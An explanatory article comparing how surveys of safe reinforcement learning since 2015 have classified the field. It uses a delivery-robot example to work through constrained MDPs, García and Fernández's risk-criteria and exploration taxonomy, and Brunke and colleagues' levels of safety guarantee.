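# How surveys of safe reinforcement learning have classified the field since 2015

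## The shared vocabulary and the surveys compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Safe reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn this way without causing harm. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as learning to maximize reward in problems where it also matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment, or both. This definition can include an agent that violates safety constraints during training but respects them once deployed. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, used a stricter definition that requires the agent to satisfy its constraints during both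 training and deployment.

Researchers wrote more than a dozen surveys of the subject between those two definitions, and few divide it the same way. One example is enough to introduce the small shared vocabulary needed to compare them.

### A robot, a corridor and a staircase

A delivery robot carries a parcel from a lift to an office at the far end of a corridor. Halfway along, a staircase opens on one side. The *state* is everything about the robot's situation that affects what happens next, such as the tile it stands on and whether it still holds the parcel. An *action* is a move to one of the four neighbouring tiles. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number, such as −1 for every move to discourage delay and +20 for the delivery. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may pick one action for each state or give each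 action a probability.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. Most work discounts it, which means multiplying a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a delivery bonus of 20 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 7. Because chance plays a part, the same policy can produce different returns on different days, and the standard objective is therefore the expected return, the average over many runs. (Some surveys use the word "return" for the average itself, which is worth remembering when reading their formulas.)

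García and Fernández point out that maximizing long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, large losses. Suppose the robot has two routes. The short one takes five moves and passes close to the stairs. In 2% of runs, the robot slips on its third move and falls, which ends the run. The wide one takes nine moves and carries no risk. Ignoring discounting, a successful short run returns 15 and a fall returns −3, so the short route averages 14.64, while the wide route always returns 11. A robot that maximizes expected return will therefore take the short route every time, without any malfunction, because in this reward function a fall is little worse than a missed bonus.

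That calculation also assumes that the robot already has good estimates of what each route brings. A new robot has none and gets them by *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Under a common method called ε-greedy, the robot takes the action it currently rates best, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. Before any learning, all the ratings are equal and every move is random, so on a tile beside the stairs the robot has a one in four chance of going over the edge. The chance that it avoids that move on ten such visits is about 6%. Even after full training, with ε at 0.1, the random choices alone send the robot over the edge on 2.5% of its visits to the tile.

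Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) observe in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary agent typically explores at random and repeats undesired actions several times before it learns. A robot learning to use stairs is therefore likely to fall more than once. Repeated falls in a simulator only use some computing time, but on a real staircase they can destroy the robot and injure someone.

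The question of how much designers must know beforehand to prevent harm comes up in nearly every survey, whether or not the survey classifies methods by it. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) holds that a model-free agent, one that learns without a model of how its surroundings respond, will "inevitably violate the constraints" because it learns only by trial and error. This seems right for a robot that starts with only a reward signal, but it no longer holds once someone gives the robot a floor plan with the stairs marked. Krasowski and colleagues accordingly base hard guarantees on prior knowledge of the system, and concede that their methods do not apply without a suitable model.

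### The constrained problem

The formal version of the corridor is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. The state therefore has to include anything else that affects what happens next, such as the battery level if a low battery weakens the robot's brakes.

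Nothing in an MDP marks a fall as harm; it is one more transition with a number attached. Nor is there one agreed account of what the mark should be. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect five definitions of safety. On one of them a safe agent never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe. On another it can always get back to any state it has visited, so that its errors are reversible. (A robot at the bottom of a staircase fails both.)

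The most common way to write a safety requirement into the problem is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It adds a cost function c(s, a), a second signal that runs alongside the reward, and a limit d. In the corridor the cost could be 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else, or it could be 1 for each step on the tiles next to the stairs. With a single cost, the problem that Kushwaha and colleagues give as the standard formulation is:

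maximize over π:  J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  J꜀(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over the runs that the policy produces. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose total cost, averaged over many runs, is at most d. This limit on average total cost is the *expected-cost constraint*. When there are several costs, each has its own limit, and the policies that respect all the limits form the feasible set. Surveys variously write the limit as d, b, ξ or ε, and the word "cost" can mislead because its meaning also varies. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) follows control engineers in using "cost" for the task objective, which is minimized, and keeps safety in a separate set of constraint functions.

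Suppose a fall in the corridor has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.01, again without discounting. The short route has an expected cost of 0.02, which exceeds the limit. The wide route has a cost of 0 and a return of 11. If the robot tosses a fair coin where the two routes part, its expected cost is exactly 0.01 and its expected return rises to 12.82. This random policy is the best one within the limit. More generally, Eitan Altman, whose 1999 book founded the theory, showed that a finite CMDP with attainable limits has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state but may have to randomize.

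Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever the robot falls leads to the same answer. The short route has the higher average reward when λ is below 182, and the wide route does when λ is above 182. At exactly 182 the two tie, and the limit d determines how often the robot may take the short one. This λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and many algorithms for CMDPs search for its value during learning, raising it while the policy exceeds its limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. The example also suggests why researchers like the constrained form. An engineer can specify "at most one fall in a hundred runs" without knowing anything about the routes, whereas the penalty of 182 depends on their lengths and would change in a different building.

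A policy that meets the formula's limit of 0.01 can still send the robot down the stairs about once in every hundred deliveries, for as long as it runs. Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a limit that holds at every step, called a *state-wise constraint*. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) is a survey devoted to such constraints. The formula's limit also applies only to the policy that solves the problem, not to the policies the robot tries during training. So the formula that Kushwaha and colleagues treat as standard does not by itself ensure the safety in training that their own definition requires.

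The CMDP also takes the rewards r, costs c and limits d as given. If the designers forgot that the corridor also contains a glass door, a perfect solution to the CMDP may go straight through it. Making the rewards, costs and limits match what the designers want is the problem of *specification*. It belongs mostly to the neighbouring literature on AI alignment, represented here by *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017).

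### What a classification scheme does

Suppose three engineers try to keep the robot off the stairs. One subtracts a penalty for falls from the reward. Another drives the robot by remote control for its first fifty runs, so that it starts learning from sensible examples. The third fits a device that blocks any move towards the stairs.

Whether the penalty, the device and the remote control are versions of one thing or three different things depends on how they are sorted. Sorting by whether the robot can fall while it learns makes the penalty and the device opposites, with the remote control somewhere in between. Sorting by the requirement they serve may put all three together, since each engineer could be aiming at the same limit of one fall in a hundred runs. A *classification scheme*, the principle by which a survey sorts methods into groups, determines which methods count as alternatives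 to each other and which differences get a name. Readers who come to the field through the survey's headings have to find the unnamed differences themselves.

Most newcomers come to the field through surveys because there are too many papers to read before choosing a method. In 2015 García and Fernández complained that the field lacked "an established taxonomy", and they supplied one. Six years later Brunke and colleagues wrote that the literature had "ballooned from tens to over a thousand publications" in the few years since its most recent review. They gave these figures in passing, as a rough order of magnitude rather than a careful count.

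Later surveys are usually justified by a gap in earlier ones, and that gap tends to reflect how the new survey classifies the field. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that recent surveys "focus on methods rather than formulations", and they sort by formulation. Gu and colleagues find that earlier surveys lack an analysis of how much training data a safe policy needs, and they make that one of the five questions around which they arrange their review.

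The clearest case is *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025; a different Kushwaha). It covers two tools from control theory: Lyapunov functions, which can certify that a system is stable, and barrier functions, which can certify that it stays inside a safe set. Kushwaha and Biron grade seven earlier surveys on their coverage of these functions and other topics. García and Fernández get the lowest mark in all three columns about the functions, which is unsurprising because most of the safe reinforcement learning work that uses them came after 2015. Kushwaha and Biron also write that every prior review stops at 2022 or earlier. This is fair for the seven they graded, but Wachi and colleagues, whose survey they did not grade, discuss work from 2023.

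The remaining two surveys are *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2023), written in Chinese, and *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026). The first keeps a division close to the one from 2015 and adds a group for offline learning, in which the agent learns from recorded data without exploring. The second covers agents that must go on learning because their surroundings keep changing. The table gives the date each work first appeared, with later versions where they matter.

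| Work | Date | Sorting principle |
|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández | August 2015 | What the method modifies: the optimization criterion or the exploration process |
| Amodei and colleagues (alignment) | 2016 | Where in the design process things went wrong |
| Leike and colleagues (alignment) | November 2017 | Whether the reward the agent sees matches a hidden measure of what the designers want |
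| Liu and colleagues | August 2021 | Whether the constraint is cumulative or instantaneous |
| Brunke and colleagues | August 2021; journal 2022 | What is known and what is learned, and how strong the guarantee is |
| Gu and colleagues | May 2022; journal 2024 | Five questions, on policy, data needs, applications, benchmarks and challenges |
| Krasowski and colleagues | May 2022; revised 2023 | How the method changes an unsafe action: replacement, projection or masking |
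| Zhao and colleagues | February 2023 | Whether safety at every step holds during training or only after convergence |
| Wang and colleagues | September 2023 | Changes to the learning process, changes to the objective, or offline learning |
| Wachi and colleagues | February 2024 | The mathematical form of the constraint, in seven formulations |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | May 2025; revised 2026 | CMDP methods, for one agent or for several |
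| Kushwaha and Biron | August 2025; revised 2026 | Type of certificate (Lyapunov, barrier or both) and its role in the algorithm |
| Tomashevskiy | January 2026 | The safe-learning mechanism that handles a changing environment |

Seven of these surveys appeared between August 2021 and February 2024. Gu and Krasowski, both at the Technical University of Munich, posted theirs with their respective colleagues in the same month, and the two schemes have almost nothing in common. Several groups classified much the same papers in different ways at about the same time, so the table is not a series of corrections in which each scheme replaces the one above it.

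## García and Fernández: changing the objective or changing exploration

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning in terms of maximizing the expected return, but much of the literature they survey replaces the expected return with another objective. They do not mention this mismatch. It has little effect on their classification, because they sort methods by what a designer changes in an ordinary learning algorithm, which does not depend on the definition.

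García and Fernández's scheme has two branches. Methods in the first change the optimization criterion, which is the quantity the agent tries to maximize. Methods in the second keep the criterion and change how the agent explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

| Branch | Group | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization criterion | Worst-case criterion | Inherent uncertainty; parameter uncertainty |
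| | Risk-sensitive criterion | Exponential functions; weighted sum of return and risk |
| | Constrained criterion | None |
| | Other criteria | None |
| Exploration process | External knowledge | Initial knowledge; a policy from demonstrations; teacher advice (the learner asks, the teacher steps in, or a mixture) |
| | Risk-directed exploration | None |

### Changing the objective

The *worst-case criterion* ranks policies by the return they bring when things go as badly as they can. One thing that can go badly is luck. García and Fernández call this inherent uncertainty, and the agent's problem is then

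maximize over π:  min over w ∈ Ω(π) of E[ R | π, w ]

where R is the return, Ω(π) is the set of runs that can occur under the policy π, and w is one of those runs. However unlikely a run is, it counts in full.

García and Fernández illustrate the worst-case criterion with an example by Heger that has three states and two policies, π and μ. The expected return is 311 + 2γ for π and 310 + 2γ for μ, so an agent that maximizes expected return prefers π. However, the worst run of π returns only 44 + 2γ, while μ returns 310 + 2γ on every run. Switching from μ to π therefore raises the average return by 1 but lowers the worst-case return by 266, so μ is the better policy under the worst-case criterion.

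Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, also supplied a learning algorithm. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action, the Q-value, of the return that follows, and moves it a little towards each new sample. Heger's version only ever moves the estimate down:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )

Here s′ is the next state, and the inner maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. A single bad experience permanently lowers the estimate.

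Optimizing for the worst case can go wrong where every policy might fail. Law (2005), in *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts a test by Gaskett in which an agent had to walk beside a cliff and its moves had random results. With Heger's algorithm, the agent learned to jump off from the start square, because the worst case was a fall anyway and each step before it added a penalty. The delivery robot in the corridor can fail in the same way. Its worst case is −3 on the short route and 11 on the wide one, so it sensibly takes the wide one. But if the wide route had a one-in-a-million chance of a fall on its ninth and last move, its worst case would drop to −9, and the robot would take the short route, where it falls in 2% of runs.

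Heger and Gaskett both proposed milder versions of the worst-case criterion. Heger's ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen level. Gaskett's averages the values of the best and worst next actions, weighting the best by 1 − β and the worst by β. At β = 0.5, Gaskett's agent was still about as pessimistic as one trained with Heger's worst-case algorithm, though it sometimes reached the goal.

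The model itself can also be wrong. Under parameter uncertainty, the designers do not know the transition probabilities exactly, perhaps because they estimated them from a few noisy runs. They write down a set P of models that they consider possible, and the agent maximizes its *expected* return under the least favourable one:

maximize over π:  min over p ∈ P of E[ R | π, p ]

If the robot's engineers know only that the chance of slipping on the short route is between 1% and 5%, the short route's average under the worst model is 14.1, still well above the long route's 11. The robot therefore takes the short route, whereas it took the long route under the criterion for inherent uncertainty, so the two subdivisions can lead to opposite choices even though they share a name.

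The *risk-sensitive criterion* balances return against risk through a parameter β. One form, which goes back to Howard and Matheson in 1972, passes the return through an exponential function:

maximize over π:  (1/β) log E[ exp(βR) ]

For small β this is approximately E[R] + (β/2) Var(R), the expected return plus a multiple of its variance.

García and Fernández contradict themselves about the sign of β. Their Definition 5, which introduces risk-sensitive criteria in general, says that a positive β means risk aversion. Below their Equation 7, the approximation just given, they say that the objective is risk-averse when β is negative. The second statement fits the formula as printed, because higher variance raises the objective when β is positive and lowers it when β is negative. The same holds in the corridor example without the approximation. The wide route scores 11 at any β because its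 return never varies. The short route averages 14.64 and scores 14.93 at β = 0.3 but 9.37 at β = −0.3, so only the negative value makes the robot take the wide route, away from the stairs.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) give the same rule for the same formula. Definition 5 is correct if the formula has minus signs, as in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025), which writes it as −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)]. The definition is therefore a matter of convention, but using β from Definition 5 in the survey's own formula produces an agent that seeks risk.

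In 2015 García and Fernández saw exponential utility as seriously limited in practice because, apart from work by Borkar and a few extensions of it, there were hardly any algorithms that could learn it without a model. That is no longer the case. Su and colleagues use the fact that the exponential objective is the number that minimizes a certain average loss, which an agent can estimate from samples. They prove that a form of Q-learning built on this loss converges to the optimal risk-averse values in finite problems, as long as the learning errors stay bounded. Granados and Pacheco study neural networks, where exponentiated returns easily become too large or too small for stable training. On a standard pole-balancing task, learning the exponentiated values directly produced an optimal policy at one of the four settings of β they tried. Their method, which works with logarithms and normalizes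 and clips the updates, produced one at all four.

The other risk-sensitive form is a weighted sum,

maximize over π:  E[R] − βω

where ω is some measure of risk and a positive β does mean risk aversion. The traditional choice for ω is the variance of the return, which Markowitz used for investment portfolios in 1952. García and Fernández list several objections to it. Variance penalizes unexpectedly good results as much as bad ones, it can understate rare disasters, and finding the policy with the best mean minus variance is computationally intractable in general.

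A second choice for ω is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the result of a step and the agent's prediction, which drives the agent's next update. In a method that Law describes, the agent multiplies the error by 1 − κ when the result is better than predicted and by 1 + κ when it is worse, so a positive κ gives more weight to the worse results. García and Fernández classify this method under the weighted sum, but the fit is loose because the method reweights individual updates and never subtracts a separate risk term.

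Geibel and Wysotzki define risk as the probability of ever entering an *error state*, a dangerous state that ends the run. They assign a cost of 1 to a run that ends in an error state and 0 to any other, so the expected undiscounted total equals that probability. If a fall is the only error, the weighted sum is equivalent to using the corridor's penalty λ. They don't simply write a large penalty into the reward because nobody can tell from the penalty how likely an error will be, and because it seems wrong, in a chemical plant for example, to measure a deadly explosion on the same scale as the plant's yield.

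They want the highest return that keeps the risk below a limit the user chooses. Their algorithm gives the risk a weight of −1 and the return a weight ξ, and raises ξ until the risk exceeds the limit. They therefore state a constrained problem and use the weighted sum as a heuristic for solving it, and García and Fernández classify the work by that heuristic.

The *constrained criterion* keeps the expected return and adds conditions:

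maximize over π:  E[R]  subject to  hᵢ ≤ αᵢ for each constraint i

The constrained criterion resembles the CMDP, and García and Fernández introduce it in Altman's terms, but they define each constraint function hᵢ as "a function related with the return". Most of their examples therefore limit the return itself rather than a separate cost signal. One sets a minimum expected return, which suits engineers who already have a decent policy and do not want exploration to make it much worse. Another caps the variance of the return. Exceptions include Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent can get back to where it started, and a system for collecting tax debts in New York State whose constraints were legal rules, business rules and staff resources. García and Fernández complain that such thresholds are hard to choose, that the constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term,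 and that limits on the return or its variance do not capture the danger in most risky domains.

The last group in the branch consists of criteria from finance. Castro and colleagues tried one of these, the Sharpe ratio (return relative to its standard deviation), on a portfolio that could include an asset with some risk of default. The resulting policy almost never bought that asset, and the researchers suggested looking at other measures.

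### A grid where variance misleads

García and Fernández reproduce an example from Geibel and Wysotzki to show that risk measures based on variance or worst outcomes can both fail to reflect the danger. An agent moves north, south, east or west on a 6×6 grid. With probability 0.21 it slips and goes in one of the other three directions. The grid has two goals, one next to the error states and one in a safer area. Reaching a goal brings a reward of 1. Everything else brings 0, including entering an error state, which ends the run.

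The worst-case criterion is useless here because the worst outcome is 0 under every policy. Variance does more harm because it can rate a policy that nearly always ends in an error as less risky than one that nearly always succeeds. Without discounting, if every run ends either at a goal or in an error state, a policy that reaches a goal with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). An agent that heads straight for the error states and reaches a goal 5% of the time by accident has a variance of 0.0475, about half the 0.09 of an agent that reaches a goal 90% of the time.

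Giving errors a return of −1 instead of 0 does not fix the measure, because both variances quadruple and their order stays the same.

How much this matters depends on how the designer uses the variance. In the weighted sum, the good policy scores higher because of its average return until β exceeds 20, which is a high degree of risk aversion. A cap on the variance is more dangerous. A limit of 0.05 rules out the 90% policy and every other policy that succeeds between about 5.3% and 94.7% of the time. If the agent cannot reach 94.7%, the best policy still allowed ends in an error in roughly 19 runs out of 20.

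Geibel and Wysotzki's own measure gives the two policies risks of 0.95 and 0.10, so only the good one meets the limit of 0.13 that they set for this grid. This is a strong argument for defining risk by the states that people want to avoid. However, the measure does not make training safer. García and Fernández point out that the agent has to enter error states repeatedly to learn these probabilities, and in the applications they have in mind, an error state means a crashed helicopter or a bankrupt company.

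### Changing exploration

The second branch starts from that difficulty. García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk setting cannot avoid every bad state without some external knowledge, and they distinguish three ways to supply it.

A designer can give the agent *initial knowledge* before it starts learning, for example by setting its Q-values from a person's recorded runs or from what it learned on a related task. Martín H. and Lope, who won the helicopter event in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, evolved neural networks from a starting population that included copies of error-free teacher policies, and they allowed only small changes from one generation to the next. But initial knowledge stops helping once the agent begins to improve on it and reaches states that the knowledge doesn't cover.

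A designer can also *derive a policy from demonstrations*. Abbeel and colleagues recorded an expert flying a model helicopter, used the recordings to learn a model of how the helicopter responds, found a good policy in that model, and then used it to fly the real helicopter. The trial and error takes place in the learned model, so failures there do not damage the real helicopter. The quality of the demonstrations limits the result, and the agent has no guidance in states the expert never visited.

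*Teacher advice* continues throughout learning. The teacher may be a person or a simple controller, and need not be an expert at the task. García and Fernández subdivide this category by who starts the exchange. In the first subdivision, which Clouse introduced in 1997, the learner asks for help. Clouse's agent asked when its Q-values for the available actions were nearly equal, on the theory that it then did not know which to choose. This works badly in a maze, where one wrong step is easy to undo, so the values are nearly equal everywhere, even when the agent knows the way.

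García and Fernández had built a method of this kind themselves, described in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014). It starts from a baseline policy that is safe but mediocre. The agent first imitates the baseline and stores cases, each consisting of a state, the action taken there and an estimated value. A new state counts as known if it lies within a distance θ of the nearest case. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action with a little random noise added to find improvements. In an unknown state, the baseline policy takes over until the agent is back among known states. The amount of noise sets the risk, and without any noise the helicopter never crashes, but the policy doesn't improve.

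They applied this method to car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. Its safety depends on their stated assumption that no error state lies within the known region. In the survey, they criticize their own design because the risk function is a step, 0 for known states and 1 for unknown ones, so the teacher may intervene too late. In a later version, the probability of following the teacher rises gradually as the agent moves away from familiar states.

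In the second subdivision, the teacher intervenes without being asked. Vidal and colleagues gave a person a wireless joystick with a button that punished the robot and handed over control, so the person could drive it somewhere better before learning resumed. García and Fernández caution that constant supervision takes time, and that the same person may interrupt the robot in one situation and let it carry on in a nearly identical one. The third subdivision covers mixtures. Rosenstein and Barto, for instance, computed each action as k times the learner's proposal plus 1 − k times the teacher's, where k measures how much to trust the learner.

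*Risk-directed exploration* is the second main group and needs no teacher. The agent keeps a measure of risk alongside its Q-values and uses both to choose actions. Gehring and Precup treat an action as less controllable if the agent's predictions about it keep turning out wrong, and they steer the agent towards controllable actions. Law combines the unpredictability of an action's outcomes with its expected immediate reward, then mixes the result with the action's long-term value to set the probability of choosing it. In both cases the agent has to learn the risk values first, so it is least protected in its earliest steps.

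García and Fernández credit this group with detecting long-term risk. This is doubtful for Law's method, which Law presents as a local measure for weighing an action's immediate risk against its long-term value.

### What the comparison tables record

García and Fernández also compare 30 methods along four dimensions: the type of learner, the size of the state and action spaces, the form of risk, and the exploration strategy. Twenty-one of the 30 are model-free. Only nine had handled tasks in which both states and actions are continuous or numerous, as they are on most real robots, and eight of those nine belong to the exploration branch. Much of the work on changing the objective had been limited to small problems, where the mathematics is easier.

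The survey's most useful finding may be that its two branches correspond roughly to safety after convergence and safety during training. In the exploration column, most objective-changing methods use standard strategies with a random component or take the action that currently looks best. García and Fernández explain that most of these methods were designed to produce a safe final policy, not to make the learning itself safe. Constrained methods are a partial exception, since they confine exploration to policies that meet the constraints. García and Fernández noticed this tendency after sorting the methods, and none of the four dimensions records it, so a reader who needs a robot that is safe from the first day has to look for the distinction in the discussion.

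In a separate table of advantages and drawbacks, García and Fernández write that worst-case and risk-sensitive methods fail to detect risky situations early in learning. A learner that asks a teacher for help is protected early, but only against immediate risks. García and Fernández propose, for future research, an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states while learning Geibel and Wysotzki's error probabilities to avoid more distant dangers. This combined method would change both the objective and the exploration, so it would belong to both branches.

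### The overlaps the authors admit

García and Fernández acknowledge that the branches overlap. They write that the second category "includes the first", because an agent with a different objective also explores differently. For example, once the delivery robot learns to value the wide route more highly, it spends less time near the stairs, even though its exploration strategy hasn't been changed. To keep the branches separate, they put any method that changes the objective in the first branch and only methods that leave it unchanged in the second.

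Constrained methods are hard to place under this rule, since the agent still maximizes the expected return. García and Fernández concede that these methods might go in the second branch, exploration, but place them in the first because they count adding constraints as transforming the criterion. They stipulate this more than they argue for it, since they also describe a constraint as a restriction on the policies the agent may use, and some teacher-advice methods restrict the agent in much the same way. For example, a method by Geramifard and colleagues, which the survey places in the exploration branch, checks each proposed action for the risk of reaching a forbidden state and substitutes the teacher's action if it fails the check.

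García and Fernández give a better reason for separating constrained methods from risk-directed exploration. They write that if Gehring and Precup's controllability became a constraint, the method would move to the constrained group, but it would also be a different algorithm with different results. The difference matters to anyone choosing a method, because a bias in exploration only makes risky actions less frequent, while a constraint is something the agent has to satisfy, if only with a fixed probability.

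Groups within the first branch also overlap. García and Fernández report proofs that maximizing exponential utility is equivalent to solving a certain worst-case problem with an uncertain model, so two of their groups partly coincide. Work by Castro and colleagues appears in two groups because it uses two criteria. The scheme is still useful because it sorts methods by the part of the algorithm that a designer has to modify, which can differ between two methods that solve the same problem.

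The scheme shows clearly how many things researchers meant by risk. García and Fernández compare 30 methods, and the risk column of their comparison has 17 different entries, including variance, error states, unfamiliar states, nearly equal Q-values and the judgment of a human observer. They conclude that a common benchmark would be hard to design, because methods that pursue different kinds of safety end up with different safe policies. The scheme also has a separate branch for methods that use outside knowledge, subdivided by when it is provided and who asks for it. A classification by objective alone would have had no place for these methods, such as the one in which a teacher uses a joystick.

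García and Fernández's scheme identifies which part of the algorithm to change, but not whether the result will hold on every run, with some stated probability, or only on average. The exploration branch includes methods that "reduce or prevent" undesirable situations, which are very different achievements to an engineer. The helicopter competition scored performance after learning, so its winners reduced crashes only indirectly, because crashes lowered the score. They share a branch with Hans and colleagues, whose agent tries only actions that it has classed as safe and otherwise follows a backup policy. García and Fernández also call a floor under the expected return a hard constraint that the agent cannot violate, although the return on any single run may fall far below the floor.

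## The control-theory view: how much is known and how strong is the guarantee

Brunke and colleagues sort methods by how strong the guarantee is and how much the designers know before learning starts, whereas García and Fernández sorted them by the part of the algorithm that changes. Brunke and colleagues wrote for both control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers. Control engineers usually start from a mathematical model of a machine and prove what it will do under known conditions. Reinforcement learning researchers usually start from data, which lets an agent adapt to new situations but makes it hard to prove what the agent will do.

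An earlier review from the control side, *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* by Hewing, Wabersich and colleagues (2020), had a similar structure. It covered ways of combining machine learning with model predictive control, which uses a model to plan a few steps ahead. It had three categories: learning the model, learning the cost function and constraints, and using model predictive control to keep another learned controller within its constraints. Brunke and colleagues have categories close to the first and third, but replace the second with a broad category of reinforcement learning. They also list the earlier paper among reviews that did not emphasize safety, which seems unfair because its subtitle is *Toward Safe Learning in Control*.

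### One problem, partly known

Brunke and colleagues write safe learning control as a single optimization problem with three components. The *system model* f gives the robot's next state from its current state x, its input u (the control engineer's word for an action) and random noise w:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

The *cost function* J measures how badly the robot does its task over N steps, so the policy should make it small. Each of the *constraint functions* c₁, c₂ and so on must be zero or less for the robot to be safe. In the corridor, one of them could be how far, in metres, the robot is past a line near the stairs, which is negative while the robot is on the safe side.

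Designers may know all, some or none of each component. Brunke and colleagues therefore split each one into a known part, marked with a bar, and a part to learn from data, marked with a hat:

f = f̄ + f̂,  J = J̄ + Ĵ,  c = c̄ + ĉ

If the delivery robot carries parcels of unknown weight, f̄ could be the manufacturer's equations for the empty robot, and f̂ the effect of the parcel on its motion. A safe learning method maps the prior knowledge P = {f̄, c̄, J̄} and the recorded data D to a policy π, written (P, D) ↦ π.

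This puts methods from both communities on one scale. If the designers know every component exactly, nothing is left to learn, and the problem is classical control. If they know nothing about how the robot moves, f̄ is zero and the agent has to learn this by trial and error. Most of the work Brunke and colleagues review falls between these two cases.

### Three levels of safety

The guarantee comes in three strengths. The formulas for levels III and II apply at every step k and for every constraint j.

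| Level | What the method provides | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| III | Constraints always hold | cⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 |
| II | Each constraint holds with probability pⱼ | Pr[ cⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 ] ≥ pⱼ |
| I, with a penalty | Violations cost something | cⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ εⱼ, with a penalty on εⱼ added to J |
| I, with a budget | Expected total stays under a limit | E[ Σₖ cⱼ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ] ≤ dⱼ |

In the penalty version of level I, εⱼ is the size of the allowed violation, and the penalty is zero only when there is no violation. The budget version is the CMDP's expected-cost constraint. One robot can combine several levels. For example, a motor's maximum force is typically a hard limit, while a preferred distance from the wall may be a soft one.

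Level II's probability, p, applies to each step separately, so the guarantee is weaker over a whole run. If p is 99% and the steps are independent, a 100-step run has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of finishing without a violation. For 99% of such runs to finish without a violation, p would have to be about 99.99%.

The formula does not require violations at different steps to be independent, and without independence the share of runs that contain a violation can vary widely. If the floor is wet on one day in a hundred and every step is unsafe on those days, each step meets the 99% requirement and 99% of runs have no violation. If no two violations ever occur in the same run, each of the 100 steps can be unsafe in a different 1% of runs, and then every run contains a violation. A designer who cares about whole runs needs a joint chance constraint, which covers all the steps at once.

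The budget version of level I can even be stricter than level II. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, each safe step costs 0, and the expected total may not exceed 0.01. At most 1% of runs can then contain a violation, whereas level II at 99% allowed violations in about 63% of runs in the independent case. However, keeping violations to 1% of runs does not guarantee that the budget is met. A robot that hits a wall in 1% of its runs, and then scrapes along it for 50 steps, has an expected cost of 0.5, well over the limit of 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly distinguishes a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode from a limit on expected cumulative cost.

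Brunke and colleagues still have reasons to put the budget at the bottom. Their formula adds up the same functions c that levels II and III use, and these can be negative. A robot that spends nine steps half a metre inside the line and one step a full metre beyond it has a total of −3.5, which satisfies any limit of zero or more. Learning algorithms that aim for a budget also often miss it, especially early in training. The levels are therefore a good guide to the kind of assurance a method offers, but not to how often the robot will cross the line.

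### Learning the dynamics inside a tube

The first of the three families starts from a model of the robot and uses data to improve it. These methods come from control theory and usually reach level II or III. Many are forms of *model predictive control*, the planning technique that Hewing and colleagues reviewed. At every step, the controller uses the model to plan a short sequence of inputs, applies only the first, and then plans again from the robot's new state.

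An ordinary planner's optimal plan often runs right along a constraint, where a small error in the model can make the robot cross it. *Tube-based* model predictive control keeps the plan away from the constraint by a margin that the designers calculate beforehand. Suppose the robot's sideways position is x and the stairs begin at x = 1 metre. In the model, an input u moves the robot sideways by u metres per step. The designers know that the uneven floor can push it by up to 0.1 metres per step in either direction.

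Without correction, these pushes could add up to a metre in ten steps. The designers therefore add a feedback rule that removes half of the gap between the robot's actual position and its planned position z at each step. Each new gap is at most half the previous one plus 0.1 metres, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds 0.2 metres, and the band extending that far on either side of the plan is called the tube.

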